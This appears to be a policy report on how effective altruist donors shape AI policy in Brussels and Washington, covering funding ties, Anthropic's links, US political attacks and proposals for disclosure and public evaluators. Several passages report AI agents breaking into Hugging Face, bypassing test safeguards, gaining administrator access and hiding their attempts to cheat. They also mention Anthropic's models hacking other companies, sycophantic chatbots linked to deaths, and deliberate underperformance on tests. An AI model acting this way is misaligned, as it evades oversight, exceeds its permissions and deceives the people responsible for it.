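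Loi and colleagues also argue that the method has no proper place for rights. When a welfare algorithm wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, it violates that person's rights, and a gain elsewhere doesn't make up for this, though in an expected-value calculation a large enough future benefit always would. Rights violations might also lead to catastrophe, by eroding democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a common danger. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists neglect this risk because it is hard to model, but admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

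This philosophy can distort policy only if attention or money is scarce. In Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that legislators in Congress feel they get "one shot" at a technology before they move on. A spokesman for the think tank RAND replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. On money, Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has spent on AI safety research, but they give no figure for spending on present harms to compare it with.

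A more concrete example is the UN Security Council's September 2026 meeting on existential risks from AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an article by a former OECD official, complains that Yoshua Bengio was the only invited speaker from outside the industry. Nobody from civil society spoke, and the briefing left out jobs and inequality. The Council's mandate covers only peace and security, as the article acknowledges, so a narrow agenda was to be expected. The article also calls for compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency for the most advanced AI, as the safety community does.

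In Brussels there is less sign that concern about extinction risk pushed out concern about rights. Companies, not the Future of Life Institute, pushed for the two changes that hurt rights groups most: the Code's softer treatment of discrimination and the delay to the rules on high-risk systems. The Institute had also signed joint letters with rights groups. Its staff evidently do not let extinction risk override everything else in practice, whatever the theory implies. But the groups' demands don't show what donors would otherwise have funded, and some of the money might have gone to rights groups.

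Events have weakened the other half of the criticism, that the risks are speculative. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a UN scientific panel published a brief on the case. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the panel found that the agents had bypassed test safeguards, gained administrator access and hidden their attempts to cheat. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

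Bengio had warned of this for years, so he is not a neutral interpreter, but the basic facts come from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in themselves. The break-in shows that developers can lose control of AI agents, at least for a time, but it does not establish a probability of extinction, so AlgorithmWatch's objection to the arithmetic still stands. The two sides also agree more about particular risks than their rhetoric suggests. Loi and colleagues approve of companies testing whether models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which is the first item on the Code's mandatory list.

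### Can experts with the same donors confirm each other's views?

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose three reports endorse a claim, and each was twice as likely to endorse it if it was true as if it was false. A reader who began with even odds should now consider the claim eight times as likely to be true as false. But if a donor picked the teams behind the reports because they already held that view, they would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, and their agreement should not change the reader's odds.

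Politico documented how Open Philanthropy's money reached think tanks, advocates and Senate staff in Washington. The foundation gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It gave RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022. Its money also supported fellows paid through the Horizon Institute, who worked at RAND, at CSET and in Senate offices. A senator could therefore hear the same warning from an advocate, a think tank and a member of staff who shared a funder.

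The claim about training future officials also rests mainly on American evidence. AlgorithmWatch's one detailed example is Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues offer only a hypothetical European parallel, in which a foundation places an adviser with a member of the European Parliament.

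The same pattern exists on a smaller scale among advocates and researchers in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute funded The Future Society, and both lobbied on the AI Act. Open Philanthropy funded the Centre for the Governance of AI. Markus Anderljung, who works there, helped draft the Code and sits on the scientific panel. A Commission official who consulted all of them would have heard from fewer independent sources than it seemed.

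The donors and their grantees reply that money does not determine findings. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that it funds many people who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and RAND said its rules stop any funder from influencing its results. Horizon said it doesn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. In August 2022, however, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added in the same document that it valued ideological diversity.

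One episode in Brussels supports the donors, because it suggests that the Institute did not give its grantees orders. In July 2023 the Institute argued against dividing general-purpose AI into tiers. Two months later The Future Society, which got 18% of that year's budget from the Institute, published a paper proposing tiers.

Even a donor that leaves every grantee free can choose grantees who will mostly agree with it. Critics of corporate lobbying make this argument about technology companies. *Innovation or irrelevance*, an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, accepts that the think tanks these companies fund may each believe their own analysis, but argues that the companies fund them because that analysis will mostly support the companies' positions. One of the think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the suggestion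 "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it had also criticised large technology firms.

That reply is almost the same as CSET's. SOMO would presumably distinguish the two cases, since it stresses that companies, unlike charitable trusts, expect a return. That difference matters for judging motives but not for counting independent voices, because selection works the same way whether the donor wants profit or safety. Anyone who discounts agreement among Google's grantees should also discount it among Open Philanthropy's. The think tank is right, however, that readers can judge an argument on its merits without knowing who paid for it.

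### Do strict rules protect Anthropic and its rivals?

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin small ones, so they may gain from strict rules even while complaining about them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that making developers apply for licences would entrench existing monopolies. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) reports that some political and technology leaders still suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that secure their dominance or let their executives decide who may compete.

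The personal and financial ties behind this suspicion are real, and most are with Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to its announcement at the time, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn is the closest link to the lobbying in Brussels because he also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, was on Anthropic's board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. By 2026 Karnofsky worked for the company. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, also invested early, according to an AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

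Moskovitz said that any profit from his investment would go back into philanthropy. This answers the charge of personal greed, but it also means that he has more money for grants when Anthropic is worth more. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models burden rich companies most and leave small developers alone. Venkatasubramanian disagreed and expected limits on who may work on risky AI to favour today's leading companies. Anthropic did not uniformly support such limits. Its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

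If the advocates were working for the companies, the two should have asked for similar things in Brussels. For the most part they did not:

| Question | Large developers | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers of general-purpose AI have duties whatever its use? | OpenAI (2022) said GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk; Google (2023) wanted duties only for high-risk uses | Yes |
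| Should the duties for the most advanced models be in the law or in a code? | Google preferred a code | In the law |
| Should an outside body assess models before sale? | Industry resisted outside evaluation during the drafting of the Code | Yes |
| Should developers check who their business customers are? | OpenAI and Microsoft publicly supported versions of this | Yes |

Only customer checks fit the theory, and the negotiators rejected them. There is less to compare for Anthropic, which signed the Code in 2025. However, the Institute complained in July 2023 that the Parliament's text might not cover Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, a gap that an advocate working for Anthropic would have kept quiet about.

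The Act's design also does little to keep out competitors, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, as the European Digital SME Alliance wanted. This could change if smaller companies' models pass the compute threshold before the Commission raises it, since the fixed cost of compliance would weigh more heavily on those companies. Anthropic's ties haven't protected it from the regulator so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

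The argument is stronger against a general slowdown, which Amodei called for in September 2026. One of the leading companies might well prefer that everyone has to slow down. But slowing down would also cost Anthropic sales, so its motives are hard to infer from the proposal alone.

### The American charge of secret coordination

That call by Amodei turned effective altruism into a political target in the United States. In mid-September, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the movement's ideology dangerous. A White House memo described it as globalist and cult-like, according to an Axios report cited in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). David Sacks, who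 advises President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Shyam Sankar of the defence company Palantir compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

These are mostly insults. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, tried to prove the case. It argued that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face break-in to run a planned campaign for a slowdown, and its timeline runs as follows:

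- **21 July:** OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident.
- **23 July:** Two members of Congress introduced bills on AI safety. Anthropic was the largest contributor to one of them and the second largest to the other.
- **28 July:** Some 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about pacing AI development, with help from two non-profits linked to effective altruism.
- **26 August:** Two research groups with donors from the movement, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the break-in.
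- **September:** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Amodei's essay followed on the 12th.

The details about Coxon are the most suggestive. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including one belonging to a lawyer at Encode AI, one of the two non-profits. Coxon clearly arranged the interview beforehand, and some people in the movement probably knew the post was coming. But companies, charities and ministries all prepare announcements with journalists beforehand too.

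The Review supports its larger claim, that one network planned the whole sequence, with only timing and personal ties. Some of the ties are very weak, such as an old account on the EA Forum or a former girlfriend. It also says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is Max Tegmark. It calls the break-in a standalone incident, although Anthropic's models had also hacked other companies. A series of real accidents would explain a burst of letters, bills and resignations even if nobody had planned them.

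Politico's older evidence of quiet lobbying is better. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and effective altruist, emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the plan was not yet final.

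In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report from a conference in New York, people from several effective altruist organisations respond that their movement has no leader or spokesperson. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. He thought outsiders sometimes misread its ideas because they are "just strange enough". The lack of a leader rebuts the idea of a cartel but not Alstott's kind of lobbying, because a dozen people in a leaderless movement can still plan a campaign together.

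Neither the Review nor the American officials offered evidence about Brussels. The European record contains grants, joint letters and meetings, most of them declared, along with MLex's claim about unnamed officials. It also shows that a donor and its grantee disagreed over tiers, and that the head of the safety unit is a career telecoms official. An email like Alstott's may exist in Europe, since the Commission doesn't publish most meetings with junior staff. But the best evidence so far of coordinated wording in Brussels is the identical request that Google and Microsoft made about discrimination in the Code.

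The American campaign has not obviously worked. Nolan and Forlini describe it as an attempt to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI, and cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In Europe, according to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen responded to Washington's opposition by promising to keep seeking an international agreement. The campaign may still do some harm in Brussels, because anyone who raises the reasonable question of who funds a scientific panel now sounds like the White House.

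### Do safety experts offset the corporate lobby?

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, defended his fellowships by arguing that governments need technical staff "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying". The same argument applies to the AI safety community in Brussels, where Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO. On this view, a few dozen specialists with charitable funding make the debate less one-sided, even if they have biases of their own.

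In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group to write ethical guidelines for AI, and 37 of its 56 members represented the technology industry. Another nine, from universities and civil society, had funding ties to large technology companies, leaving at most ten without a known link. SOMO blames the group's make-up for the Commission's decision to regulate AI through product safety rules and industry-led standards. By contrast, all 13 people who led the drafting of the Code in 2024 came from outside the companies.

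Corporate lobbyists have also been less open about whom they speak for than AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies under its own name. During the talks on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the Parliament voting advice on behalf of small businesses. When journalists asked, most of the listed businesses did not remember signing it, and Google had paid for the Council's EU work. The Council replied that it discloses Google's support on its website.

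However, SOMO overstates the companies' victory. It claims that self-regulation through codes of conduct prevailed in December 2023, but the final Act contains binding duties that the Commission can enforce with fines. Other actors therefore offset some of the corporate lobbying, though the Parliament deserves most of the credit.

The counterweight argument only works where safety experts and companies disagree, as they do on outside testing. The AI safety community has mostly said little about copyright, discrimination at work or the energy that data centres use, so its presence did not make up for the missing trade unions, authors and human rights lawyers. An expert panel with as many safety specialists as industry representatives would still be unbalanced on those subjects.

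### Concern outside the AI safety community

If people with no connection to these donors reach the same conclusions, it matters less that the donors' experts agree with one another. In August 2026 the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets issued a joint warning about the most advanced AI models. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports their reasoning that such models can find and exploit software flaws quickly, while defenders have to check each repair before installing it. The authorities also warned that if many banks rely on the same infrastructure, one attack could disrupt all of them, and a disruption lasting several days could spread to the wider economy.

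These supervisors have no obvious reason to please effective altruists. But their statement was about hacking, and in it they did not endorse the fear that AI systems will escape human control.

On 16 November, two of the Commission's own advisory bodies, its chief scientific advisers and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, went further. In a joint statement on the Ethics Advice Mechanism's website, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argued that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that safety should be an absolute condition for developing AI. They said lower-risk uses could proceed faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse needed stronger testing and human oversight. The Commission called it unusual for the two groups to issue a joint statement, according to *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*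 (2026), a commentary by DG Humana, an institute that studies technology and human dignity.

Their advice combines the two camps' concerns. The statement raises autonomy and irreversibility, which are typical worries of the AI safety community, but it also defends fundamental rights and democratic accountability and warns against weakening existing laws. The two groups advise the Commission on many subjects, from ecology to neurotechnology, so they do not need a crisis in AI to justify their existence. They may still have taken some ideas from the AI safety community, whose arguments had been public for years.

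CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) is weaker evidence. CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, wrote in September that the debate over AI risk was becoming divisive. It attributed the belief in catastrophic risks to "some" and noted that fears of losing control had grown with the spread of AI agents. The paper shows that a mainstream think tank considered the subject important, but it doesn't show that CEPS shared the fears.

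In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. In November, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI, with contributions from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, and the chief executive of Mistral. On 1 December, several ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report, notes that this call followed new warnings from Anthropic. If the ministers were reacting to those warnings, their call is not an independent check on them.

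Concern about advanced AI has therefore spread well beyond effective altruism, and the summer's break-ins probably did more to spread it than any donor. Almost all of this happened after July 2026. These events make the community's warnings look better founded, but they aren't evidence that the Commission had balanced advice when the experts drafted the Code in 2024 and 2025.

### Disclosure, mixed panels and public money

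David Skaggs, a former board chair of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from" when foundations pay for congressional fellows. Members of the EU's scientific panel already declare interests that could compromise their independence, but no rule specifically requires them to disclose who funds their employers. A simple added rule would require panel members, drafters of codes and contracted evaluators to name every donor that supplies more than a tenth of their employer's budget.

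Such a rule would have produced the names of four of The Future Society's five main contributors in 2023. Two of those names do not identify the original donor, so the rule would need to cover original donors too. Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, but it does not add independent experts to a field that has too few.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, proposed a stricter rule that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. Applying this rule to the scientific panel would remove many of the people who know how to test advanced models. Academics whose universities depend on industry money would remain unless the rule covered them too.

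Mixed panels address the range of concerns more directly. The advisory forum moved towards this on 16 November by electing two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had criticised the Code's treatment of human rights, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. The scientific panel has no such arrangement, and its chair and vice-chair both come from organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI.

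The UN's panel of 40 experts offers another approach. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel's July report covered the control of AI agents as well as cyberattacks, the concentration of computing power in two countries, and chatbots whose flattery has been linked to deaths. A panel like this is less likely to overlook a whole class of harm, but it may be slower to judge technical questions, such as whether a model deliberately underperformed on a test. Its members can also still share a donor, even if they have different jobs.

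Only public money would change who pays the experts. In their November statement, the Commission's advisers called for Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Finland and Estonia asked for the same in a letter before the Dublin meeting, and Hungary wanted a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Zwetsloot said he hoped governments would one day have enough permanent experts to make fellowships like his unnecessary.

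Many of the first hires would come from the AI safety community, since few others have the skills. They would keep their opinions, but their salaries would no longer depend on donors who share them. Governments have their own interests too. A Commission that wants European AI companies to succeed might not welcome a harsh report on Mistral, so public evaluators would need protection from their employer as well as from lobbyists.

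The cost would be small compared with what the EU already plans to spend on AI. The Commission is mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. These are large computing centres for European developers. A thousandth of that sum, €30 million, is about fifteen times The Future Society's 2023 budget. EU leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.
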